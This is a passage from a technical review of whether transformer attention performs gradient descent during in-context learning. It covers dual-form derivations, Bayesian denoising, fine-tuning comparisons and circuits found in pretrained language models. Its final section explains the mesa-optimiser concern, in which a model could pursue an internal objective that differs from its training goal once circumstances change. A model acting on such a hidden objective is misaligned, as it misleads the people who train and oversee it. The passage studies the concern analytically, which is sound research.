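| Subspaces, softmax | $\alpha\beta=1/3$ | $1.607\times0.194=0.312$ |
| Spheres, softmax | $\alpha=1$, $\beta=10$ | somewhat different, nearly the same loss |
| Clusters, softmax | $\alpha=1$, $\beta=10$ for clusters of zero width | $\alpha\approx1$, $\beta=5.127$ |

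On the subspace task, softmax attention came close to linear attention by keeping its scores small. On the spheres, the loss depended mostly on the product $\alpha\beta$, so quite different pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ performed about equally well. Reversing the signs of both also works there, because every point on the sphere has an equally likely opposite point.

The largest discrepancy is in the clusters, where the trained $\beta$ is only about half the predicted value. Smart and colleagues note that their prediction neglects the width of the clusters. For clusters of this width, the best estimate is

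$$\tfrac16\,x_q+\tfrac56\sum_k b_k\,\mu_k,$$

where the $\mu_k$ are the centres and the weights $b_k$ come from a softmax of $\mu_k^\top x_q/0.12$. If the context consisted of the centres themselves, this would be a gradient step of size $5/6$ on the energy with $\alpha=1$, which keeps one sixth of the old query. A full step is no longer ideal.

Limited context probably lowers $\beta$ further. Each cluster has only about 62 tokens. With $\beta=10$, a typical query's scores within one cluster vary so much that one or two tokens receive most of the cluster's weight. With $\beta=5.127$, the weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average of 13 tokens.

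The subspace experiments also tested whether the layer had learned a general rule. A layer trained only on 8-dimensional subspaces could denoise subspaces of other dimensions with a mild loss of accuracy, if the context was long enough. This agrees with the formula, in which the best $\alpha\beta$ depends on the two variances but not on the subspace or its dimension.

Gabet and colleagues study two clusters with centres at equal distance from the origin, where the context is infinitely long and its tokens are noisy too. They prove that no stack of linear-attention layers can come arbitrarily close to the best error. Two softmax heads can give the exact posterior mean, while one head can do so only if the variance of the clusters equals that of the noise. When they trained two heads in two dimensions by gradient descent, the excess error came close to zero.

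### Gradient step or posterior mean

The two descriptions agree for a general reason. Let $p$ be the density of noisy observations, meaning how common each noisy value is. For any clean distribution and normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean as

$$x_q+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(x_q).$$

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the best denoiser as taking a gradient-ascent step on the log-density. For context tokens of equal length and $\alpha=1$, $\beta=1/\sigma^2$, the energy is $-\sigma^2\log p$ plus a constant, with $p$ estimated from the context, so it is lowest at the most common noisy values. In the example with clean values $\pm1$ and noise of variance 1, the two bell curves merge into a single peak at 0, and repeated steps climb there even though 0 is not a clean value.

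Mean shift is a long-established clustering method that moves a point toward higher density by repeatedly replacing it with a weighted mean of nearby data. *FLSL* (2023) shows that the mean-shift update has the form of attention when the vectors have equal length.

The best denoiser always equals a gradient step, so showing that a trained denoiser takes one adds no evidence about how it works. The posterior mean also explains more about the trained weights, because it is the estimate that minimises squared error, which is what training minimises, and this determines $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The gradient description doesn't determine either value or explain why the layer should stop after one step. Smart and colleagues choose the step size $\gamma=\alpha$ because it reproduces the layer.

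A badly tuned layer also passes the gradient test. In the $\pm1$ example, a head with $\beta=3$ would return $\tanh(1.5)=0.905$, which is an exact step on the energy for $\beta=3$ but a poor estimate. The trained cluster layer, whose $\beta$ is about 5, also takes an exact gradient step to the extent that its matrices are scaled identities, but it only approximates the posterior mean.

The energy is more useful for predicting the effect of changing the layer, such as by shortening the step, adding a residual connection or applying the layer a second time. We can also use it to predict whether repeated steps end at a midpoint or in separate clusters. These predictions don't assume that the layer estimates anything well.

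Both descriptions are useful when the context tokens are noisy as well. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (Smart, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that first cleans its context. In each layer, every token moves a fraction of the way towards a weighted mean of the tokens, in which closer tokens have more weight. This is a short gradient step on an energy that changes as the tokens move. The number of these layers depends on the noise variance. A final attention step then compares the original noisy query with the cleaned tokens and returns a posterior mean. A long skip connection carries the original query to this last step, so that an estimate is not treated as a new observation.

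In simulations with two clusters, this design's error approached the best possible value as the context grew and layers were added, but too many layers make the tokens collapse together. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues set all the weights by hand and state that they have not established that trained multi-head transformers use the same mechanism.

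## Rewriting any attention layer as a weight update

The matches described so far all depend on particular matrices, and most also depend on a particular task or loss. Another group of papers removes these conditions by rewriting the output of any attention layer, on any prompt, as the output of a simpler model after one gradient step. The algebra is short and correct, but it applies equally to layers that have learned nothing, which limits what it can explain.

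### The dual form

Consider linear attention with keys $k_i=Kz_i$, values $v_i=Vz_i$ and the query $q=Qz_q$. Moving the brackets gives two forms of its output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,(k_i^\top q)=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_ik_i^\top\Bigr)q.$$

On the left, the layer multiplies each value by its score and adds the results. On the right, it first combines the keys and values into a weight matrix, then multiplies that matrix by the query. For example, suppose the keys are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, their values are 2 and 3, and the query is $(1,2)$. These keys and values are the two data points from the first worked example of gradient descent. The scores are 1 and 3, so the output is $2\cdot1+3\cdot3=11$. The weight matrix has a single row, $2\,(1,0)+3\,(1,1)=(5,3)$, and multiplying it by the query also gives 11.

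Gradient descent builds weight matrices in the same way. If a linear layer computes $Wx$, each training input $x_t$ adds a product $e_tx_t^\top$ to $W$. The error signal $e_t$ is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times the learning rate. The trained layer therefore computes

$$W_0x+\sum_t e_t\,(x_t^\top x),$$

which is the output of the initial weights plus linear attention over all the training inputs. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, credit this result to work by Aizerman and colleagues from 1964. They used it to see which training examples a trained network draws on for a given output. In their setting the training really happened, and the error signals came from a known loss.

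Explanations of in-context learning apply the argument in reverse, starting from the values in an attention layer and treating them as error signals from a training run that never took place. But many different training runs would produce the same matrix. A single example with input $(5,3)$ and error signal 1, for instance, also produces the matrix $(5,3)$. Dai and colleagues used the dual form in 2022 to describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Their derivation covered only linear attention, and Ren and Liu object in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* that it left the loss and the training data unspecified.

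### What softmax adds

Softmax attention uses the exponential of the score, which is not linear in the query. A kernel's feature map solves this problem. For single numbers, the features $\varphi(x)=(1,\;x,\;x^2/\sqrt{2!},\;x^3/\sqrt{3!},\dots)$ give

$$\varphi(k)^\top\varphi(q)=1+kq+\frac{(kq)^2}{2!}+\dots=e^{kq},$$

and a similar map exists for vectors. The softmax output is then

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{D(q)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\varphi(k_i)^\top\Bigr)\varphi(q),\qquad D(q)=\sum_j e^{k_j^\top q}.$$

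The expression in brackets is again a weight matrix, but it depends on the query through the softmax denominator $D$. With keys 0 and 1, $D$ is 2 for the query 0 and about 8.4 for the query 2, so the matrix for the second query is less than a quarter as large. Ren and Liu call $D$ a constant, which is true only for a fixed query. Because the matrix changes with the query, no single trained model gives all the predictions, as in classification.

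### A dual model and its loss

Ren and Liu define a dual model $f(x)=W\varphi(x)$, whose weight matrix $W$ is the iterate, and the loss

$$L(W)=-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^\top\,W\varphi(k_i).$$

The training inputs are the keys and the labels are the values. A gradient step of size $\eta$ adds the matrix in brackets above, so the updated model's output for $q$ equals the output of the attention layer. The step size cancels because the loss is divided by $\eta$.

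If the query token also attends to itself, its own term in the sum becomes the initial matrix $W_0$. Ren and Liu interpret $W_0$ as the information available without any examples. But $D$ also includes the examples, so $W_0$ shrinks as the prompt grows. If the query token and three examples all have the same score, the initial model given by $W_0$ returns a quarter of what the layer would return without examples.

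The paper compares this loss with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by making its outputs similar for two altered versions of the same item, such as two crops of a photograph. Many methods also push the outputs for different items apart. Here, a token's key and value are the two altered versions, and $W$ learns to map one to the other. The first version of the paper was called *In-context Learning with Transformer Is Really Equivalent to a Contrastive Learning Pattern* (2023). The version published at NeurIPS in 2024 has a more cautious title and lists differences between the two. For example, attention pushes nothing apart, and it uses the learned mapping to produce its answer, whereas the contrastive methods discard theirs after training.

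Ren and Liu also prove a generalisation bound. They treat the $N$ context tokens as random draws from all the tokens relevant to a task, and limit the size of $W$ to $w$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the matrix with the lowest loss on the $N$ tokens has an expected loss that exceeds the best possible by at most the order of

$$\frac{w\rho d\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}K_S}}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

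Here $\rho$ limits the length of the values and predictions, $d$ is the output dimension, and $K_S$ contains the kernel value for every pair of tokens. If the keys have bounded length, the trace grows in proportion to $N$, so both terms shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. The bound is relevant to a single step because the loss is linear, so a gradient step from zero points towards this lowest-loss matrix. But the bound limits only the loss defined above, and a low value of that loss does not guarantee correct answers.

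### Several layers

For a stack of attention layers, Ren and Liu use one dual model per layer, and each trained model's outputs supply the training data for the next. *In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm*, a 2024 workshop paper, reaches a similar result for linearised attention, including with the mask that hides later tokens. The result requires no assumptions about the parameters.

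A greedy layer-wise algorithm trains one layer at a time. Ordinary fine-tuning instead computes an error at the final output and uses it to adjust all layers. The rewritten updates cannot depend on this error, because each layer finishes computing before later layers start. So even if every layer takes a gradient step, the whole network need not behave like a fine-tuned one.

### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

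Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, place the weight change in the feed-forward network that follows the attention layer. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query token without the context, $a_C$ its output with the context, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. The update is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Multiplying by $a$ gives $\Delta W\,a=W(a_C-a)$, so $(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa_C$. The changed network therefore gives the same output without the context as the original network gives with it. For example, let $W=(3,1)$, $a=(2,0)$ and $a_C=(1,1)$. The original network outputs 6 without the context and 4 with it. The formula gives $\Delta W=(-1,0)$, so the new weights are $(2,1)$, and the changed network outputs 4 without the context.

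The update has rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. Of all the changes to $W$ that achieve this match, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. If the block has a residual connection, a bias in the feed-forward network must change too. Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

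Later work extended the formula to more realistic designs. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every token position and standard layer normalisation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs of Gemma, Llama, Falcon and other language models. Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars and compared its output with that of a patched copy that received no prompt. With 32-bit arithmetic, the two models produced the same token every time. With 16-bit arithmetic, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a numerically more stable patch raised this to 100%.

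The patched copy needed new weights for every token, and computing them required running the original model on the full prompt first. The patch therefore cannot predict what the model will do with a prompt. It is also only one of infinitely many possible patches. Goldwaser and colleagues note that, in theory, changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole prompt.

### What the implied loss measures

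In the two-point example, the loss of the dual model for linear attention is, up to a constant factor,

$$L(w)=-2w_1-3(w_1+w_2)=-5w_1-3w_2.$$

This is the same linear loss that appeared earlier as another way to read one least-squares step from zero. It has no minimum. The weights $(2,1)$ fit both data points perfectly and have a loss of $-13$. The weights $(5,3)$ predict 5 and 8 where the answers are 2 and 3, but their loss is lower, at $-34$. Multiplying them by ten lowers the loss to $-340$.

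Ren and Liu acknowledge that their loss can fall to minus infinity. For regression, they suggest limiting the length of the weight vector to that of the true one, and state that the minimum is then the true vector. In general, this is true only if the inputs vary equally in every direction. In the example, the limit is $\sqrt5$ and the lowest loss is $-13.04$, at about $(1.92,\,1.15)$ instead of the true vector $(2,1)$.

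The labels in this loss are a further problem because the layer's own value matrix produces them. Suppose an attention layer gives the correct output for every question, and the sign of its value matrix is then reversed. The outputs and the labels both change sign, so the identity still holds, and the layer still counts as succeeding at its implied task even though every output is now the opposite of the correct answer.

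Dherin and colleagues also derive a gradient form by adding context tokens one at a time and writing each resulting change in $W$ as a gradient step on a loss specific to that token. They acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be written this way. If the weights change by $G_i$, a gradient descent step of size $h$ on the loss $-\operatorname{tr}(G_i^\top W)/h$ produces that change. A random walk through weight space is therefore gradient descent in this sense, and so is a series of steps that each raise the error on the examples.

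### Layers that should fail the test

The dual form applies to any attention layer, whether or not it has learned to optimise, so it cannot by itself show that a trained layer has learned to do so. Ren and Liu state that their equality holds for arbitrary weights, "or even random initialization". Dherin and colleagues write that their dynamics apply to any prompt and any weights, and that in this general setting there may be no task or meaningful learning to compare them with.

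The claims in the earlier cases can be false. Von Oswald and colleagues compared their trained layers with a gradient step on a loss fixed in advance, the squared error on the given answers. A random layer would fail this comparison, and even their trained softmax layer with one head did not fully match the gradient step. If one sign in the KQ matrix of Zhang and Cao's classification layer is wrong, the layer can leave examples misclassified forever, but the dual form still describes it exactly.

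Goldwaser and colleagues found that their weight update fails for one type of block. If the block normalises the feed-forward network's output to a fixed length and has no trainable scale, its weights cannot absorb every change caused by the context. Whether the update works depends on which parameters the block has, not on how they were trained. They also state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer executes the learning algorithm.

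Even when a layer takes a real gradient step on an inner loss, that loss need not be a goal. Test-time training layers compute such steps, but when Liu and colleagues retrained them with the gradient's sign reversed, performance did not suffer. They also replaced the queries with keys, which should have disrupted retrieval, and performance again changed little.

### The defenders' reply

Dherin and colleagues describe the weight update as a mathematical equivalent, comparable to studying a step-by-step algorithm through a continuous equation, and do not claim that the model computes it. They think the useful part is what each gradient contains, which is a measure of how much a new token changes the attention output. They also show that, with suitable matrices and linear attention, their update becomes an optimisation step on the squared error. This recovers the construction of von Oswald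 and colleagues, which also requires particular weights.

Their experiments go beyond the identity by comparing the implicit updates with those from fine-tuning the feed-forward weights on the same examples. In a transformer pretrained on linear regression, the two kinds of update pointed in nearly the same direction and lowered the test loss in a similar way. An untrained network would be a useful control because it could fail this test. Such a control is needed because Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that untrained language models scored about as well as trained ones on an earlier set of similarity measures.

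Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. The updates shrank towards zero as the context grew with attention, but stayed unstable with the recurrent network. They take this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But softmax attention computes an average, and each new example changes an average less than the one before, so some of this convergence should also appear in an untrained attention layer.

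Ren and Liu argue that treating attention as optimisation lets researchers borrow ideas from representation learning. They tested three changes to attention. The first adds a penalty on the size of $W$, to stop the loss from falling without limit. The second passes keys or values through small extra networks, and the third subtracts some of the least attended tokens from the values. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on four standard tasks: judging grammar (CoLA), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), rating sentence similarity (STS-B) and recognising whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The scores below are the best of six settings for each change on each task.

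| Task | Unchanged | Penalty | Extra networks | Subtracted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.9 | 58.9 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| STS-B | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| RTE | 68.2 | 65.7 | 71.1 | 67.2 |

Only the extra networks helped on all four tasks, and they also gave the model more parameters. Picking the best of six settings also favours the changed models. The penalty is the most informative case because the theory predicts that a positive one should help. On linear regression, a positive penalty made the result worse, while a negative one sped up training. The best CoLA score also came from a negative penalty, which worsens the problem the penalty was meant to solve. The paper suggests that a negative penalty helps by preserving more information in the attention weights.

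*Batch-ICL* (2024) also starts from the dual form and develops a prompting method that does not depend on the order of the examples. The sum of key–value products supports this idea because reordering its terms does not change the result. This argument does not require interpreting the sum as a gradient.

The most practical result so far is a way to replace a prompt with a fixed weight change. This is a stronger claim than the identity, because one change must work for every query. It can fail: *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) found no general way to fold a prompt into the existing weights of a linear-attention layer, and had to add bias terms. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, settle for an approximation. They run the model with and without an instruction on a set of sample inputs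 and record the difference $\delta_i$ in attention output at each token. The average difference gives a fixed vector to add to the model's bias. A least-squares fit gives a fixed change to the weight matrix,

$$\Delta=\Bigl(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i a_ia_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention output without the instruction. The averaging also gives a reason for an existing technique, in which researchers steer a model by adding the average difference between its internal vectors on two sets of prompts.

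In Gemma 3 1B, these patches matched the full prompt on adding and multiplying short lists of numbers, with 100% accuracy. For translating single French words, accuracy was 92.7% with the patch and 97.4% with the prompt. For naming a country's capital, it was 47.6% with the patch and 79.0% with the prompt. The patches could also store invented word pairs, with 91% accuracy for 32 pairs, but accuracy dropped sharply when the question was worded differently from the one used to compute the patch. These experiments test whether one weight change can replace a prompt across many inputs. The method needs only the recorded differences in attention output, and would work the same way without the gradient interpretation.

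## What the reading explains about pretrained language models

The exact matches between attention and gradient descent come from small networks trained on lists of numbers, or from weights that researchers set by hand. Models trained on text also learn from examples in a prompt, and researchers have recently traced part of how they do it.

### How current models label sentences

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies the pretrained models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three to four billion parameters each. Each prompt contains up to twelve labelled sentences. The labels can be arbitrary, such as "foo" after every compliment and "bar" after every complaint, so the models cannot have memorised what the labels mean.

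The models solve this task by lookup. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", to the label token that follows it, so that token holds both the class and the label. When the model reaches the query sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of the matching examples.

Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and moved internal vectors from one prompt to the other. They measured the model's preference for the right label in nats, where a preference of 2 nats makes one label about seven times as likely as the other. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt shifted Qwen's preference by 7.18 nats. Moving only the attention values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of that shift. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence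 of the other class shifted the preference by 2.87 nats, and this time the keys accounted for most of the shift, 2.35 nats. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats.

The circuit resembles a weighted vote, which has the same formula as one kernel gradient step from zero, so the circuit is compatible with the gradient reading. But it does not need an error signal. An example counts because its class matches the query's, whether or not the model would have labelled that example correctly without help.

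Two other parts of the circuit have no counterpart in a gradient step. The upper-layer heads attend to the labels only if an earlier signal indicates that some label has appeared at least twice. Otherwise they attend to the start of the prompt and favour neither label. A gradient step would use every example from the first one on. About two dozen further heads push the model's output away from the most recent label. Removing them nearly triples the model's preference for the right answer, but leaves it biased towards whichever label came last.

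### Comparing the behaviour with known algorithms

Other recent studies compare a model's answers with those of a known learning method. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B up to 30 examples from six text-classification datasets. They gave the same examples to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the closest examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The language models agreed slightly more often with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with the logistic regression.

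This result is stronger evidence against a fully fitted linear classifier than against a single gradient step, because a first kernel step from zero is itself a vote. Each prompt also used the examples most similar to its query, which favours a nearest-neighbour method. On some datasets, the language models clearly used knowledge from outside the prompt. With ten examples of film-review sentiment, both classifiers scored 72–73%, while the language models scored 90–93%.

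There is some evidence of learning from errors. Narnoli and Surdeanu describe a 2025 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues found that rare examples influence a language model more than common ones, as they do in people. Error-driven learning, unlike a plain vote, predicts this effect because a surprising example produces a larger error. The evidence is only behavioural, though, and other mechanisms could also give surprising text more weight.

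Kaneko and Baldwin tested their reinforcement-learning version of the idea in five models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families. Each prompt listed eight of the model's own earlier outputs with their scores. On two prompt-improvement tasks, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. Attention weights also rose with the scores.

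These correlations fit the construction, but the prompts listed the outputs from worst to best, so a preference for recent text would produce them too. When Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores and left the outputs in place, the correlation fell to about zero. This rules out a preference for recent text only if they computed the correlation with the original scores, because such a preference would not correlate with the shuffled scores either.

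A direct comparison with fine-tuning, meaning further training on the examples, has a different problem. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) used 16 examples each of six simple tasks, such as antonyms and capital cities. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with several gradient methods. They also had frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, edit Qwen's weights directly without using gradients.

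The fine-tuned models gave the same answer as in-context learning on 81–83% of test items, and the edited models did so on 83–85%. The changes in the model's internal vector after the last layer were also similar to the change caused by the examples, with a cosine similarity of 0.72–0.82 for fine-tuning and 0.67–0.87 for the edits. Because updates made without any gradient were about as close to in-context learning as gradient updates were, closeness on these measures cannot show that in-context learning uses gradients.

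Fine-tuning and in-context learning also generalised differently. On five new wordings of the prompt, the fine-tuned models scored between 17% and 30%, while in-context learning scored about 80%. In-context learning had an advantage in this comparison because its examples used the new wording too.

### The first comparisons with fine-tuning

The claim that pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent dates from late 2022. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) derived it from the dual form of linear attention, then tested it on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six classification datasets and up to 32 examples per prompt.

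They designed the fine-tuning to resemble in-context learning as closely as possible. It used the same examples in the same order, took one gradient step per example, and changed only the key and value matrices. They then compared the results on four measures.

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
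| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention scores within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On the SST-2 sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning corrected 91.8% of the answers that fine-tuning had corrected, slightly less than its accuracy on the whole dataset. That overlap is no larger than we would expect from two unrelated methods. On some other datasets the overlap was larger than expected, though the answers that a weak method corrects are probably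 the easier ones.

The cosine similarities in the second row are above chance but correspond to angles of nearly 80 degrees. Dai and colleagues also added momentum to attention, by analogy with gradient descent, and trained a model with 350 million parameters. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. Their momentum term gives recent tokens more weight, which they note can help language models regardless of the analogy.

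Deutch and Magar repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model in 2023 and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. This scaling gives two unrelated changes a shared component from the original output. For random changes $\sqrt3$ times as long as the original output, the similarity is 0.25 instead of zero. Without the scaling, the average similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

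They then ran the same comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Averaged over the five datasets they report, the similarity of attention outputs was about 0.09 for both trained and untrained models. A model that kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere scored 0.12. On a corrected measure of attention scores, the trained model scored 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. Their summary that untrained models do at least as well is therefore true for only one of the two measures.

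Deutch and Magar also objected that fine-tuning adjusts each layer with information from later layers, which a forward pass cannot use. They designed a variant that avoids this by making each layer predict the next word directly and updating it from its own error. This raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of the changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336. Both similarities are still low, and they could not rule out that the variant did better only because its updates were larger.

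Their evidence concerns the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the transformer itself. Von Oswald and colleagues make a different claim with their constructions, in which the gradient is that of a small model defined by the prompt. Deutch and Magar stress that the two uses of "gradient descent" are incompatible.

### Weights, order and output probabilities

Shen and colleagues tested both claims on LLaMA-7B, also in 2023. One of their arguments is that, at the size of LLaMA's token vectors, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate all the token vectors and adjust the matrices to match, a linear-attention layer performs the same calculation with dense matrices. The lack of zeros therefore does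 not show that the calculation is missing.

Shen and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on the order of the examples. A gradient step on the average loss over all the examples gives the same result whatever order they are in. But when the researchers put eight examples in ten different orders, the model's output probabilities varied considerably, and by more than those of models fine-tuned on the examples with SGD or Adam, two common training methods whose results can depend on order.

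Deutch and Magar reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes one step per example. Such stepwise updating is closer to what a language model could do, because its mask stops earlier tokens from attending to later ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that with such a mask the gradient-descent construction becomes an online method, which processes the examples in sequence. Its step size does not shrink, so it may never converge. The order effect therefore rules out a single step on the average loss as a full account, but is compatible with some sequential method.

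Shen and colleagues also compared the output probabilities from in-context learning with those from fine-tuning on one to eight examples for 200 passes. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only one layer's value matrix, where von Oswald and colleagues' construction puts the small model. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two orders of the same prompt. Fine-tuning the whole model on eight examples reached 42% accuracy on a news-topic dataset, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. But training for 200 passes poorly approximates one gradient step, so these results are mostly evidence against the comparison with full fine-tuning.

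### What separates the one-layer account from a real model

The constructions put an example's input and answer in the same token, while text puts them in different ones. Gao and Gao's results largely resolve this mismatch for sentence labelling, because the middle-layer heads bring the class and the label together at the label token. There, one can be read through the keys and the other through the values, which suits the least-squares and kernel constructions. But Zhang and Cao's classification layer needs the product of input and label, and the circuit shows no sign of it.

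Ordinary prompts contain no stored classifier whose weight vector a layer could improve. The closest known equivalent is a task vector (also called a function vector), a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents the task and changes little from one query to the next. Optimisation could produce this vector, but no experiment described here shows layers improving it by correcting errors.

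In Qwen3-4B, no single head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a preference of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. If many heads match the same classes and copy the same labels, their outputs add up, and the one-head formula can still describe the group. But the formula leaves out a lot. Only about 60% of the effect of changing an example's class passes through the reading heads, and strengthening a few of them cannot replace the rest.

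In theory, feed-forward networks can supply the features that attention uses in its optimisation step. The sentence classes in Gao and Gao's circuit could be such features, since classes are much easier to compare than raw words. Normalisation keeps vectors at similar lengths, as the kernel derivation assumes, but it weakened the match with gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' regression experiments. The proofs do not describe how either component behaves after training on text, so this gap is mostly open.

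A question in discrete text, such as one about a capital city, has no obvious squared error. The model can also usually answer it without any examples, so the examples mainly indicate which kind of answer to give. Made-up labels bring the task closer to the theory because the model has to learn them from the examples. When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, their circuit explained only the examples' influence on the answer, while the influence of the words' meaning came from elsewhere in the model.

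### Induction heads and function vectors

The best-known alternative is the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes it as a pair of heads in consecutive layers. The first stores information about A at the token for B, and the second finds that token and copies it. The paper also reports that Olsson and colleagues attributed most in-context learning to this mechanism in 2022.

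Later work found more flexible induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested has induction heads in its later layers that learn from the prompt which continuation to attend to. Disabling the heads that supply these induction heads with earlier context confirmed that they depend on that context. Gao and Gao describe their reading heads as induction heads that match on a class instead of a word.

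An induction head adds up copied answers, weighted by a match with the query, as a kernel step from zero does. The induction-head and gradient descriptions are therefore alternative accounts of the same formula. The name "induction head" fits better when the match is a simple comparison of tokens or classes and no later layer corrects the result.

Function vectors are a more distinct alternative. Researchers run the model with and without examples, take the average difference in its internal vectors, and add that difference to a run without examples. If the model then performs the task, the vector must carry much of what the examples provided. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), by Yin and Steinhardt, found that the heads that produce these vectors overlap little with induction heads and are in slightly deeper layers. Yin and Steinhardt disabled each group of heads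 to measure its importance. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises their results as showing that larger models rely mainly on the function-vector heads when they learn from a few examples, and that induction heads may be a precursor during training.

Skianis and Likas tested how well a single task vector can replace the examples in a prompt. They used a simple script to write the vector into the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, gated by a detector for the prompt's format. Without examples, the model then reached 84% on antonyms and 90% on capitals, compared with 94% and 97% with examples in the prompt. It reached 38% on translation into French, compared with 87%, and 1% on doubling a number, compared with 81%. The script tuned only the vector's layer and strength, so a better version might score higher. But the results suggest that one fixed vector works well when the model only has to recall an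 answer, and poorly when the answer requires calculation.

Recognising a known task and learning a new one may therefore use different mechanisms. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) likewise describes in-context learning in models trained on web text as a mix of general pattern matching and reliance on the statistics of particular patterns.

### Does a gradient step make a model a mesa-optimiser?

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019, meant a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. The safety concern is that this objective could differ from the training objective. The model might then perform well in training but pursue something else when circumstances change.

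Von Oswald and colleagues use the term more broadly, calling their trained transformers mesa-optimisers because they "learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass". The optimisation arises in training rather than by design, and the prompt defines the loss it reduces. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited the claim to attention-only transformers on the simple problems they had studied, and said he was looking for ways to test it in pretrained models.

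Another post on the forum, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, reviews that paper and the one by Dai and colleagues. The post accepts the result for one linear-attention layer but argues that it is less surprising than it sounds, because one gradient step on a linear model is a simple linear operation. It also points out that the match is weaker with softmax, and that GD++, the variant that matched the deeper networks, has extra parameters to tune.

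He is much harsher on Dai and colleagues. They built into their fine-tuning several of the properties they list as common to fine-tuning and in-context learning. Updates that improve accuracy may also resemble each other more than they resemble random noise, whatever produced them. Skianis and Likas later found such a resemblance on word tasks, but two of their edits gave Llama-3.2-1B 100% accuracy on arithmetic with almost no similarity to the change caused by examples. The post compares calling every attention layer an optimiser to calling a rock in a pipe an optimiser because it reduces the flow of water.

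The comparison is fair for the dual form, which applies to any attention layer, but less fair for the trained regression layers, which matched gradient descent when they might not have. Even so, one fixed optimisation step lacks most of the features that concern safety researchers.

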